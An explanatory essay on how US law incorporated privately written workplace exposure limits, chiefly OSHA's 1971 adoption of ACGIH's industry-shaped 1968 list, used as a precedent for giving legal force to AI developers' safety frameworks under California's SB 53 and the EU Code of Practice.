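# Industry-shaped exposure limits in US law as a precedent for writing AI safety frameworks into law

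## How privately written standards become law

Governments often give legal force to technical rules that private bodies wrote. An engineering society or trade association may publish a building code, a specification for oil tanks or a test for toy safety, and it becomes binding when a statute or regulation refers to it. Lawyers call the usual technique incorporation by reference. Bremer (2022) explains in a teaching guide that a company can face penalties under a standard whose text is not in the official code, because the text is often in a copyrighted collection that the private author maintains.

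In 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required employers to meet limits on chemicals in workplace air taken from a 1968 list. The list came from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association whose members mostly worked for government. Most of the legal limits have not changed since 1971. In 2025 California and the European Union gave legal weight to the safety frameworks that artificial intelligence developers write for themselves. How well the older case applies to the newer ones depends largely on who can change the duty once it is law, and by what procedure.

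### Exposure limits and safety frameworks

An exposure limit is a maximum concentration of a substance in the air workers breathe. Concentrations of gases and vapours are usually measured in parts per million (ppm), so at 100 ppm, a million litres of air contain 100 litres of the vapour. The limit typically applies to the average over an eight-hour shift, according to *Reaching the limit on PELs* in the trade magazine Safety+Health. A worker who spends four hours at 150 ppm and four hours at 50 ppm therefore has an average exposure of 100 ppm, which meets a 100 ppm limit.

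Some of these limits are legally binding, while others are only recommendations. A permissible exposure limit (PEL) is law, and OSHA can cite an employer who exceeds it. A threshold limit value (TLV) is a recommendation that ACGIH publishes and revises yearly. ACGIH believes nearly all workers can be exposed at that level daily over a working lifetime without harm. The federal research institute NIOSH proposes a third set, recommended exposure limits (RELs), which OSHA may use in drafting rules. ACGIH sets TLVs based on health alone, without considering cost or technical feasibility. For that reason, according to OSHA's website, ACGIH does not think governments should adopt TLVs unchanged. OSHA lists the recommended limits beside its own and advises employers to consider them, because it believes some exposures within the legal limits may still be hazardous.

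A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It is usually built around capability thresholds, each tied to required safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sets one threshold at the ability to solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The company must secure such a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft by most malicious attackers before developing it, and must verify the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities before releasing it. A hygienist with a sampling pump can check any factory against an exposure limit in ppm, but checking a model against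 the hacking threshold takes a set of test problems, a human baseline and a judgement about whether the testers drew out everything the model could do.

### Four ways to give private text legal force

Suppose a private association recommends a limit of 100 ppm for a solvent, the limit becomes legally binding, and a later study finds harm at 25 ppm. How the law adopted the limit determines what must happen before employers have to change anything.

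Fixed-text adoption writes one dated edition of a standard into law, either by printing its contents or by citing its title and year. Later editions have no legal effect. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits incorporation by reference to the edition approved by the Director of the Federal Register and expressly excludes future revisions. OSHA's *Incorporation by reference* rule requires the agency to publish a document in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, before it can enforce any other edition. Section 6(b) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 governs changes to the duty itself. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*, the federal appeals judge Tatel (2007) lists the main steps: OSHA must publish the proposed rule and allow thirty days for comment, and anyone adversely affected by the final standard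 then has sixty days to challenge it in court.

When the study appears, the association may cut its recommendation to 25 ppm in the next edition, but an employer whose air averages 90 ppm still complies with the law. The employer's duty changes only after the agency has proposed the lower number, heard objections, issued a final rule and defended it against any lawsuit. Getting the first number into law can take far fewer steps. OSHA adopted the 1968 list under a temporary power in section 6(a) of the Act. OSHRC, the commission that hears disputes over OSHA citations, has noted that this power required no notice or comment.

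A moving reference avoids this delay. The law refers to whichever edition of the private standard is current, so the body that writes the standard changes the legal duty whenever it publishes a new edition. In the example, if the association's committee votes for 25 ppm, the employer at 90 ppm is in breach as soon as the new edition comes out, although no official has done anything. If the committee instead raised the limit to 200 ppm, the law would loosen the day that edition came out.

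An OSHA rule about labelling gave the TLV list this status. The Hazard Communication Standard of 1983 required chemical manufacturers to put warnings on hazardous products and supply safety data sheets, and it defined any chemical in the "latest edition" of the list as hazardous. On 31 January 2006 ACGIH published an edition that, by the manufacturers' count, added five substances and lowered the values for nine others. The National Association of Manufacturers went to court, arguing that the new list had in effect amended a federal rule without notice or comment. The court, in an opinion by Tatel, dismissed the petition as some twenty years late, because the rule had always required companies to treat as hazardous whatever ACGIH currently listed, and the new edition did not change that obligation. The court did not decide whether a reference of this kind is lawful.

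### Why US law usually requires a date

*Incorporation by Reference* (Bremer 2013), a study of federal agency practice, describes moving references, which automatically adopt the latest edition of a standard, as prohibited and defends the prohibition. With a dated edition, companies and officials can tell what the law requires on a given day. The agency also judges each edition for itself, which matters because a new edition may not serve the public even if the previous one did. In 2011, OSHA gave a constitutional reason, saying that adopting the latest editions automatically would delegate the government's regulatory authority to the standards organisations and deprive the public of the comment period.

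That statement is based on the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars the federal government from giving unsupervised governmental power to private actors. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) traces it to two Supreme Court cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that based minimum wages and maximum hours on agreements between the largest producers and the mine workers. Smaller producers would have had to obey rules that their competitors had negotiated. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld an amended law under which boards of producers only proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them.

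An agency's supervision of a private body can be light. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a scheme in which a private company prepares the figures behind a telecommunications levy, because the company's recommendations cannot take effect without an agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". A law that adopts a fixed edition of a private standard easily meets that test, since a public body chose the edition. A law that adopts a private list along with its future updates is less likely to pass, because no agency approves the new text before it takes effect.

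"Prohibited" still somewhat overstates the restriction in practice. The labelling rule had been in force for more than two decades when the manufacturers' case failed. Congress has gone further in drug law, where the statutes of 1906 and 1938 define "drug" to include any article in the United States Pharmacopeia, a privately written compendium. *Is the Incorporation of the United States Pharmacopeia into the Food, Drug* (Stark, 2018) argues that this definition unconstitutionally gives lawmaking power to a private organisation. The doctrine is also unsettled where private bodies enforce rules as well as propose them. Two federal appeals courts disagree about a private authority that polices horse racing. One held that review by the Federal Trade Commission comes too late to make the authority subordinate, and the other found the oversight sufficient, at least against a challenge to the whole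 statute. Requests for Supreme Court review were pending in September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

States have similar rules. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Incorporation by Reference*, an Illinois regulation does not include amendments or editions issued after the date it specifies. In California, the problem has also arisen in reverse, when an association of plumbing officials tried to hold the state to an old edition. It argued that the state had to adopt the 1991 Uniform Mechanical Code, which it had published jointly with another body, rather than the 1994 version, which the other body had published. The California Court of Appeal rejected the argument in *International Assn. of Plumbing etc. Officials v. California Building Stds. Com.* (1997), because accepting it would have given a private organisation a veto over state regulation.

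### Plans and codes

The other two forms leave more of the content outside the law. A legislature can require each company to write and follow its own plan. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does this for developers of the most advanced AI models. The company decides what it will do about each topic the legislature requires the plan to cover, and it can revise the plan within whatever conditions the statute sets.

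Suppose the solvent law had instead required each employer to write and follow its own plan, and one employer had set a limit of 100 ppm. The study would have no legal effect until the employer rewrote its plan. The employer could then choose 25 ppm, choose 60, or keep the old limit, and a competitor could choose differently. An inspector could penalise the employer for running at 140 ppm but not for keeping to 100 ppm, whatever the study found. To impose 25 ppm on everyone, the legislature would have to amend the statute or empower an agency to set a number. The objection in *Carter Coal* has less force here, since a company that writes its own plan makes no rules for its competitors. However, the company can also relax its own duty by rewriting the plan.

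The effect of letting companies judge hazards themselves depends on whether anyone can overrule them. Under OSHA's 1983 labelling rule, the agency could. Manufacturers had to evaluate any chemical that was on neither OSHA's list nor ACGIH's, and one sound study with statistically significant evidence of harm was enough for the chemical to count as hazardous. A manufacturer could decide that the study was unreliable or did not apply, but OSHA could check that decision against the rule's standard and issue a citation if it disagreed.

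A voluntary code can also give companies a recognised way to show that they meet a broad, binding duty. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has this role under the EU's AI Act. In the solvent example, a statute might require employers to protect workers from serious harm, while a code treats keeping exposure to 100 ppm as good evidence that they have. After the study, whoever maintains the code can lower the figure to 25 ppm through the code's own procedure, without a change to the statute. Until then, an employer at 90 ppm can still point to the code, although a regulator might argue that the broad duty already requires more. An employer that never signed the code has to prove by other means that its workers are safe, which becomes harder as soon as the study is published.

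If the code requires each signatory to choose its own number, the example becomes the self-written plan again. The EU code partly works this way. METR notes in its template that the Code does not prescribe the template's risk tiers or their safeguards, and that developers may adopt others.

Optional standards can become outdated too. An OSHA rule required storage tanks to follow "acceptable good standards of design" and cited a 1951 American Petroleum Institute specification for riveted oil tanks as one means of complying. The institute withdrew the specification in 1974 and never replaced it. OSHA (2005) removed the citation thirty-one years later. The citation became outdated because it was written into a regulation and named a specific edition. An agency can instead put such references in non-binding guidance, which it can update without a comment period. Bremer advises agencies against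 using guidance to avoid the updating problem. An agency may struggle to punish a company that ignores the guidance unless the company has also broken the underlying rule, and nominally optional standards often become binding in practice without the public having had a chance to comment.

### Older safety regimes as analogies for AI law

AI lawmakers, like OSHA in 1971, could start from documents that others had already written. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observed that many AI companies had published frameworks with thresholds meant to trigger concrete safety measures, but reserved judgement on whether companies would follow their own frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. By the time the report appeared, at least one framework had affected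 a release. In May 2025, Anthropic added stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed.

Bommasani and colleagues drew on six older cases. They used the early internet to show how design choices persist. Its architects built it for a small, trusted community, and the security gaps outlasted that community by decades. Tobacco and energy companies had known more about the dangers of their products than they told the public, and from this Bommasani and colleagues concluded that outsiders must be able to verify what an industry reports about its own risks. Pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts were shorter examples of regulation that worked. They did not suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco firms, and they noted that a state can regulate a building within its borders far more easily than software that crosses them.

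Workplace exposure limits are not among the six. Building codes come closest in legal form, because private bodies write model codes that governments then adopt, as California did with the mechanical code in the 1997 case. The review credits building codes with constantly incorporating advances in engineering and fire safety, and pesticide regulation with re-evaluating products as the science changes. It does not discuss who writes building codes or how a new edition becomes law.

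The reviewers' advice on thresholds is more relevant to the solvent example. For the thresholds that determine which companies a law covers, they urged policymakers to make sure a mechanism exists for changing both the values and what is measured. OSHA has had a mechanism for changing its limits under section 6(b) since 1970, but most of the limits it adopted in 1971 are still law.

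## How the threshold limit values were written

The limits that became law in 1971 came from a committee of unpaid volunteers who met about twice a year. ACGIH approved the committee in 1941 so that state and federal hygienists could work from one list of safe concentrations. According to *The TLV Journey*, an anniversary article in the profession's magazine *The Synergist*, scientists had evaluated very few workplace chemicals at the time, and the committee turned to the judgement of industry professionals where data were missing. The committee issued a list every year from 1946. The lists gave "maximum allowable concentrations" at first and threshold limit values from 1956.

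The founders disagreed about what a limit was for. William Fredrick, the first chair, described three possibilities in 1946. A limit could mark the concentration at which a worker just escapes injury. It could be set lower, to leave a margin of safety. Or, as well as preventing injury, it could keep the air free of smoke, dust and smells that are unpleasant but harmless. According to The Synergist, the list moved towards the last of these.

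By 1988 ACGIH was qualifying its claim to protect nearly all workers. It said that a small percentage might feel discomfort at or below the limit and a smaller percentage might become ill, but it did not say how small these percentages were. In its *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction*, ACGIH now warns that the values are not fine lines between safe and dangerous conditions, and that they are neither regulatory nor consensus standards.

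### Where the committee got its information

The best account of the committee at the time of the 1968 list is an October 1968 talk by its chairman, Herbert Stokinger, a toxicologist at the US Public Health Service. *Current Problems of Setting Occupational Exposure Standards* (Stokinger, 1969) describes a committee of 14 men. Five were physicians, and most of the rest were hygienists, toxicologists, engineers and chemists. Several evaluated factories as their regular job.

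Stokinger also classified 414 of the limits on the 1968 list by how the committee had developed or checked them. The committee had relied on industrial experience, meaning medical records and epidemiological studies from plants, for 157 of them (38%) and on analogy with other substances for 101 (24%). It had used long-term inhalation tests on animals for 83 (20%), experiments on human volunteers for 45 (11%), and other animal tests, mostly by mouth, for the remaining 28.

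"Industrial experience" describes where the exposed people worked. Government staff collected some of this data, so the 38% is not the share that companies supplied. The asbestos limit, for example, came from a Public Health Service survey of textile plants published in 1938. Companies also ran some of the animal tests.

The mixture was similar in an earlier count. Stokinger attributed 42% of the values on the 1955 list to animal experiments and about a third to evidence with some industrial basis. A small number were what critics had called "educated guesses", and Stokinger defended them. The wartime atomic bomb project had set its uranium limit equal to the lead limit after reviewing very little animal data, and years of later research costing $500,000 produced almost the same figure.

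Companies held most of what was known about exposure and illness in American factories. Before 1971 no federal agency regulated hazards in general industry, state agencies had few staff and little laboratory capacity, and university researchers depended on companies for funding and access. No law required companies to share their findings. In 1964 the committee tried to get them to do so by announcing in advance which limits it meant to change. The replies contributed to 9 of that year's 23 additions.

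Stokinger still thought the response was "pathetic". A 1965 review had found that only seven companies in the American chemical industry had contributed significantly to the basic data for new limits, and only two of those had made major contributions. "The TLVs are industry's values," Stokinger told the 1968 audience. This was part of a complaint that companies had sole responsibility for testing their own products but either did not run long-term studies or did not publish them. He was not admitting that industry had written the limits.

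When companies did take part, they had considerable influence. In 1963 the committee began to examine more closely whether its existing limits were suitable. For beryllium, quartz, uranium and vanadium pentoxide, it reviewed the published reports and then took the action it and the industry had "mutually agreed upon" by letter. For chromates, it met for a day with the industry's doctors and hygienists. Investigators had found a 29-fold excess of lung cancer among chromate workers in 1950, but the air in those plants exceeded the recommended limit, so nobody knew whether the limit itself was low enough. The company representatives reported no new cancers since the plants had improved their controls. The committee concluded that the limit was probably satisfactory, though Stokinger admitted that ten years was probably too short a time to be certain.

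### Letters that nobody could find

Two independent consultants, Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem, later went through the list looking for company influence. *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem 1988) draws mainly on the 1986 edition of the Documentation, the companion volume in which the committee gives its reasons for each limit. Wherever an entry cited an unpublished letter or internal company report, they judged from the full text whether it had been important in setting the limit or classifying the substance as a carcinogen. Some entries named a person without an employer, so they traced the employer through professional directories, old publications and calls to retired committee members. They acknowledged that other experts would draw up slightly different lists.

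By their count, unpublished company communications were important in setting the limits for 89 substances and were the only basis for the limits on another 15. Those 104 substances were just over a sixth of the total, which was fewer than 600. For 25 of the 89, the committee had not printed the correspondent's affiliation.

Castleman and Ziem also tried to obtain the documents. In 1985 New Jersey's health department had asked ACGIH and the companies for material on 67 substances while preparing fact sheets on chemicals. Nine of 17 companies sent old documents or commented on their work. Castleman and Ziem then searched papers that federal employees on the committee had left at NIOSH. In all, they found written copies of far less than half of the material. Stokinger told them that some of it had come by telephone and was never written down.

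Some of the evidence Castleman and Ziem did find was weak. The entry for zinc stearate, a powder used in making rubber, cited many years of experience in the rubber industry without ill effects. B.F. Goodrich, the source of that statement, had thrown away the correspondence and said that no organised study of the workers had existed. In another case, the committee wrote that a DuPont test on six rats had caused no deaths, but left out that DuPont's report also recorded shrunken testes in all six. Castleman and Ziem could not tell whether DuPont had ever given the committee that finding.

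These results show how many limits an outsider could not check. They are weaker evidence on whether the limits were too high, since a company letter can also argue for a lower number, and Castleman and Ziem did not compare the 104 limits as a group with the rest of the list. Limits outside the United States also rested on poor evidence. West Germany had adopted the ACGIH values in 1955, and when its experts reviewed 150 of their limits, they found that fewer than 10% had adequate support from animal tests and field experience.

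The evidence about who drafted the limits is more damaging, at least for the 1970s. V.K. Rowe of Dow Chemical joined the committee as a liaison member in 1970, with a Dow colleague, Theodore Torkelson, as alternate. James Morgan of DuPont joined in 1972. ACGIH listed such people as consultants and maintained that they did not officially vote, but the committee's minutes show that it gave them primary responsibility for major products of their own firms. Torkelson was responsible for vinyl chloride from 1971, along with a long list of Dow solvents and pesticides.

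Early in 1972, for example, the committee proposed listing dimethyl sulfate as a human carcinogen. DuPont, the chemical's only US manufacturer, sent Stokinger an unpublished study of its workers and asked that few people see it. The study concluded that the chemical was not known to have caused cancer in them, but it had not followed workers after they left or retired. Morgan was responsible for the substance on the committee from 1972 to 1976. In 1977 the committee set a limit of 0.1 ppm, ten times the figure West Germany had adopted in 1971.

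At least one insider objected. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official and longtime member, wrote to Stokinger on retiring in 1975. Elkins pointed out that volunteers had found the limit for ethylene glycol intolerable within minutes or seconds, and that an industry representative had apparently recommended that limit. Elkins added that industry representatives often proposed limits well above the levels at which their own plants took action.

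### The limits in injury suits

Companies had reason to care about the TLVs whether or not they were law. When an injured worker sues, the manufacturer can argue that it expected exposures to stay below the TLV, that experts considered the TLV safe, and that it therefore could not have foreseen the harm. If the measured exposure was below the limit, the manufacturer may also deny that its product caused the illness.

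Industrialists sought to use exposure standards as a legal defense before ACGIH existed. In 1935 a group of them met to plan a response to claims for hundreds of millions of dollars over lung disease from dust. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a planning document from that year that called for authoritative dust standards, which would "act as a defense against personal injury suits" if companies complied with them. The meeting led to the creation in 1936 of the Air Hygiene Foundation, which had 200 corporations and trade associations as members.

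The same lawsuits discouraged companies from handing over data. In the 1960s an industry-backed foundation set up an anonymous repository where firms could deposit health records for the committee's use. A society of company doctors worried that lawyers in damage suits might subpoena the files, and the repository produced little of value. A firm that knew of illness at exposures below the limit therefore had reason to keep quiet, because disclosure could both lower the limit and give plaintiffs evidence. Plaintiffs' lawyers also used the critics' work, and one surviving copy of Castleman and Ziem's 1988 article bears a plaintiff's exhibit stamp.

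### How many people were affected below the limit

Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, checked whether the studies the committee cited showed that the limits protected nearly all workers. They started with the 1976 Documentation, in which 225 of 488 limits relied at least partly on human experience, and collected 80% of the published references. They kept only studies that established the exposure, the number of people exposed and how many of them were affected, which left 158 groups of people and 70 substances. The groups ranged from one person to 1,802, with a median of 10 or 11.

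They then repeated the exercise for the 1986 edition, using only studies of exposure at or below the limit. The table shows both sets of results. r², which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with another.

| Roach and Rappaport's results | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Substances with usable data | 70 | 29 |
| Groups of people | 158 | 72 |
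| People at or below the limit | 2,706 | 3,238 |
| Share of them adversely affected | 17% | 14% |
| r², exposure relative to the limit against share affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| r², limit against exposure measured in the cited studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |

An effect on one person in six or seven is hard to reconcile with "nearly all workers". But the effects were of very different kinds. In the 1976 data, irritation affected 93 of the 174 people in studies of irritants, many of whom were volunteers in test chambers. For limits meant to prevent damage to health, 369 of 2,524 people were affected, or about 15%.

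The overall percentages also depend heavily on a few large studies. One study of tetryl, an explosive, supplied 1,182 of the 2,706 people in the 1976 total, and only 4% of those 1,182 were affected. Without that study, the 1976 figure rises from 17% to 27%. In the 1986 data, one group of 784 people exposed to quartz accounts for half the cases, and without it the figure falls from 14% to 9%. The totals are too unstable to estimate the risk at a typical limit, but they do show that the committee often cited studies in which people exposed at or below its limit had been affected.

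### Did the limits record what industry could achieve?

Roach and Rappaport also concluded that many limits reflected the exposures that the committee thought industry could achieve. If the committee had considered only health, few people should have suffered effects at or below a limit, and the share affected should have risen as exposure climbed past it. In the 1976 data, many people were affected below the limit, and exposure relative to the limit was almost uncorrelated with the share affected (r² = 0.005). The limits did correlate with the concentrations measured in the cited studies (r² = 0.26), and a typical limit was within a factor of two of the average measured exposure.

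They next reread the papers behind 28 of the limits and compared them with the committee's stated purpose. For 21 of the 28, researchers had already reported adverse effects below the limit. The committee had set the limit for chlorine dioxide at 0.1 ppm to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but in the study it cited, 7 of 12 workers breathing less than that had slight bronchitis. The ceiling for butyl alcohol was 50 ppm, and all ten volunteers in a 1943 experiment had felt pronounced throat irritation at that level.

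Health concerns could not explain such choices, so Roach and Rappaport looked for another influence and found a hint in Stokinger's writing. In 1968 Stokinger had praised limits drawn from a decade or two of plant experience as "realistic", because they avoided the large safety factors that lead to "wasteful over-engineering". Roach and Rappaport acknowledged that they could only guess at the precise nature of the other influences.

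The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. If one chemical causes harm at 1 ppm and another only at 1,000 ppm, a committee that cared only about health would set very different limits for them. Factories would also keep the more dangerous one at much lower concentrations, and experimenters would give volunteers much less of it. Limits and measured exposures would therefore correlate across the list even if nobody had considered feasibility. Existing limits can also influence exposures, since an employer who tries to meet a limit will produce exposures close to it.

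The higher figure for 1986 also reflects how Roach and Rappaport selected the data. They restricted that search to exposures at or below the limit, so no chemical with a low limit could appear with a high exposure, and that alone would produce some correlation. The near-zero result for 1976 is ambiguous too. It pools small groups, dozens of chemicals, and effects as different as a sore throat and scarred lungs, which could hide a real relationship between dose and harm for each chemical.

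The comparison of 28 limits with their sources, which does not depend on any correlation, holds up better. It shows that the committee tolerated effects that its definition seemed to exclude. It does not show that feasibility was the reason, but individual decisions provide some evidence of that. A committee report in 1948 acknowledged that the limits balanced health against cost to industry. In 1957 the committee raised the limit for lead from 0.15 to 0.20 milligrams per cubic metre of air. It explained that long experience had shown no harmful absorption at the old level, but gave no reference. Later editions of the Documentation observed that many industries had found 0.15 difficult to achieve.

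At a meeting in 1970, a General Motors hygienist said the company used 0.15 as its own guideline. That statement and Elkins's remark about companies' internal action levels suggest that Roach and Rappaport's conclusion should be modified. Some limits appear to have been looser than what well-run plants already achieved, and closer to what an industry as a whole could meet without much trouble.

### The defenders' replies

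Stokinger answered the critics in 1988 by saying that in more than forty years no serious health effects had occurred when exposures stayed at or below the limits. Roach and Rappaport asked why, in that case, the committee had cut the limits for benzene and vinyl chloride by so much. Asbestos also casts doubt on Stokinger's claim. According to Castleman and Ziem, it was evident by 1964 that nearly half of all asbestos insulation workers were dying of occupational cancer or asbestosis, and their average exposure had been of the same order of magnitude as the limit.

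Ernest Mastromatteo, who chaired the committee in 1988, defended the limits as health-based recommendations drawn from the available published science, each with published documentation. He conceded that the limits might not protect unusually susceptible workers. That concession does not cover cases like butyl alcohol, which affected every volunteer, and 15 of the limits rested only on unpublished company reports, contrary to his claim about published science.

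Others defended the members' integrity. William Christensen, an Air Force hygienist who had recently left ACGIH's board, called the critique biased in a letter to its journal (*From Our Readers*, Purcell, Sinclair and colleagues, 1988). He cited a general belief that nobody who stood to profit from a value influenced the final decision. He wrote mainly to oppose a merger with a larger association that had more private-sector members, partly because he thought a merger would damage that belief. In a 1990 editorial, Dennis Paustenbach pointed to more than fifty journal papers in which the early committee had opened its methods to criticism (quoted at length in a newsgroup post, *ACGIH*, Hamilton, 1996). He wrote that by modern standards the committee's members would count as zealots whose only purpose was to protect workers.

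That may well be true of many of them, and it is compatible with most of the critics' findings, because even a conscientious volunteer with no laboratory and no power to demand records has to work with what companies send. In the mid-1980s the committee's annual budget was $30,000, most of which went on travel and lodging for meetings. Elkins, who also replied in 1988, partly agreed with the critics and hinted at "chicanery" by industry consultants.

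Stokinger's long-standing complaint about missing data is a better defence against the claim that industry wrote the limits. If it had, Stokinger would in effect have been industry's own chairman, and he would hardly have spent years asking it for information. But a company can also influence a limit by choosing when to report data. In September 1966 a DuPont safety subcommittee noted that it was important to report data that ACGIH could use in setting limits, particularly where DuPont thought the present limit was too low. Reporting data on that principle would tend to raise limits, even if every figure was accurate.

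ACGIH changed its published reasoning after 1988. The new edition of the Documentation, issued from 1991, cited only published literature. Castleman and Ziem argued in 1994 that the association had concealed corporate influence instead of removing it, because it had deleted the company citations without reviewing the limits that depended on them. The ACGIH committee had not examined the limits in the previous five years for 85% of the substances whose entries it revised in 1991. When a member revising the entry for ethylene oxide recommended reviewing its limit, the committee voted against doing so.

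They were also unimpressed by ACGIH's policy on conflicts of interest, which required members who suspected a conflict to discuss it with the chair. Members did not have to disclose, even to ACGIH, who paid them for consulting. ACGIH's *Operations Manual* (2021) now commits the committee to peer-reviewed literature and a process free of conflicts of interest.

### What can be shown about the 1968 list

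Most of the evidence against the committee concerns lists later than the 1968 list that OSHA adopted. Dow's and DuPont's representatives arrived from 1970 onwards. Of the 15 limits that Castleman and Ziem traced solely to companies, only two have a company source dated before 1968, one from Shell and one from Dow. Roach and Rappaport analysed the 1976 and 1986 editions of the list. But many of the studies they reread were from the 1940s and 1950s, so the 1968 committee could have known that people had been affected at those levels.

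The few well-documented earlier cases do not all support the same conclusion. In the case of vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, industry scientists argued for a strict limit and industry representatives persuaded the committee to postpone it. The limit was 500 ppm. In 1961 Torkelson and other Dow scientists published animal tests that showed effects at 100 ppm, and they recommended a limit of 50. The committee proposed to adopt 50 on the advice of a scientist at the oil company Esso. In February 1966 Stokinger met 50 company representatives in Pittsburgh, who said that industrial experience suggested 50 ppm might be too low. Torkelson then suggested waiting for more experience, and the committee did. The limit was still 500 ppm in the 1968 list.

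The committee raised its arsenic limit fivefold in 1948, the same year British researchers published strong evidence of lung and skin cancer in a factory that made arsenic sheep dip. It published no reason until 1962, when it cited the experience of a smelting company, which the company's medical director had supplied in a confidential report. The 1963 limit for tetraethyl lead, the petrol additive, rested mainly on industry representatives' word that the Ethyl Corporation kept to that level without apparent harm to its workers. In 1967 Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading medical expert, privately urged the committee to drop the limit because he would not risk exposing men to that much, but the committee kept it. On 1 April 1968 DuPont reported encouraging results from its own workers. Within two days the committee decided to raise the limit, and the higher figure took formal effect in 1970.

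The asbestos limit was originally based on government data from the 1938 survey. Castleman and Ziem, however, consider that survey and an earlier one by Pennsylvania officials strong evidence that workers exposed below the limit would eventually develop asbestosis. Consultants to asbestos companies sat on the committee in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1968 the committee considered requiring supplied-air helmets for workers handling crocidolite, the variety of asbestos it had linked to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. It dropped the idea before that year's list came out.

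Benzene is a more complicated case, because the committee had cut the limit from 100 ppm in 1946 to 25 ppm in 1957. By 1966, British writers from both industry and government were urging the committee to replace its 25 ppm ceiling with an average of 10 ppm. The committee proposed the change in 1968 but did not adopt it until 1977. An American industry consensus standard had adopted the same 10 ppm average in 1969, although it allowed higher brief peaks.

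The 1968 list can fairly be called "industry-shaped", though "industry-written" would go too far. Companies held much of the evidence and decided what to release, and in several important cases the committee changed or kept a limit based on what companies told it. But the committee's chairman was a federal employee, its evidence included government surveys and animal tests as well as company experience, and company staff were not yet in charge of the limits for their own products. How many of the 414 limits would have been lower without company influence is unknown, because neither critique counted them and much of the correspondence is gone.

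## The 1971 adoption of the 1968 list as federal law

ACGIH's *Threshold Limit Values for 1967* (1967) recommends against using its values in legislative codes and regulations. If a government used them anyway, ACGIH asked it to respect the intent of the preface and provide for keeping the list current. Federal officials adopted the 1968 edition, first for companies that sold goods to the government and then for almost all private employers.

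### From government suppliers to every private employer

The list's route into federal law began with the Walsh-Healey Public Contracts Act of 1936, which covers contracts to supply the federal government with more than $10,000 of materials, according to OSHRC. *Occupational Safety and Health Law* (Howard and Smith, 2021) traces the first federal workplace safety and health standards to the Act. The Department of Labor drew on private bodies when it wrote the safety rules for these contracts. Its 1960 rules, *Safety and Health Standards for Federal Supply Contracts*, cited the publications of the American Standards Association, the National Fire Protection Association and others.

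The department's later contract rules date from 20 May 1969, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The rule on air, *Gases, vapors, fumes, dusts, and mists*, refers to the ACGIH list by title and year. Contractors had to keep exposures within the values in the 1968 edition or provide protective equipment. These values were now binding on contractors, but a factory that sold only to private customers still had no federal exposure limits to meet.

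Congress removed that restriction with the Occupational Safety and Health Act, passed in December 1970 and effective from 28 April 1971. For two years from that date, section 6(a) required the Secretary of Labor to adopt any "national consensus standard" and any "established Federal standard" as an OSHA standard as soon as practicable, unless doing so would not improve safety or health for specifically designated employees. The Secretary could adopt these standards without public notice, comment or a hearing.

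A Senate committee had explained the shortcut in a passage that the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit later quoted in *Deering Milliken, Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1980). The committee wanted national standards as quickly as possible and preferred ones that industry already knew. It saw no need for another round of comment because the people affected by a consensus standard had already reached substantial agreement on it, and an established federal standard had already gone through the procedure required by the law under which it was issued.

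The threshold limit values fitted this reasoning badly because no consensus procedure had produced them. They qualified for adoption only because the Labor Department had already put them in its rule for government suppliers. The case for skipping public comment in 1971 therefore depended on whatever scrutiny that rule had received when it applied only to those suppliers. Manufacturers without federal contracts would have had little reason to take part in that scrutiny.

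OSHA published its first standards on 29 May 1971. *Occupational Safety and Health Standards* (1971) covered ladders, cranes, welding and electrical wiring as well as air contaminants. Most employers had until 27 August to prepare, and in the meantime states could apply to keep enforcing their own standards. Employers already subject to the older federal rules got no delay, because OSHA assumed they knew what those rules required.

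The May text cited ACGIH's 1970 list and printed its values. On 13 August OSHA replaced the whole section on air in a revised *Occupational Safety and Health Standards* (1971). The new version no longer mentioned ACGIH, though most of the values in its tables came from ACGIH's 1968 list. OSHA gave "greater intelligibility and accuracy" as its reason for the revision. The change brought the law back to the edition named in the contract rule, which was the established standard that section 6(a) allowed OSHA to adopt.

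### About 400 limits from ACGIH and about 25 from ANSI

In *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), OSHA wrote that about 400 of the limits came from ACGIH's 1968 list. About 25 others came from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), formerly the American Standards Association, a private body that publishes standards for many industries. The May text lists these limits in a separate table, with the number and year of each ANSI standard. The ANSI standards qualified as national consensus standards in their own right, and a few dated from 1970 or 1971, after the contract rule.

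ANSI was by design closer to industry than ACGIH, whose committee did not need industry's agreement. The Labor Department accepted ANSI's standards because the people "interested and affected" had reached substantial agreement on them. For a chemical limit, those people include the companies that make and use the chemical.

There is little direct evidence of how closely the older association worked with companies on chemical limits. A summary of the American Standards Association's *Minutes of Committee on Allowable Concentrations of Toxic Dusts and Gases* records that the committee sent a draft limit for carbon tetrachloride to Dow and other companies in 1941. This does not show that the companies chose the limit, and ACGIH also consulted manufacturers.

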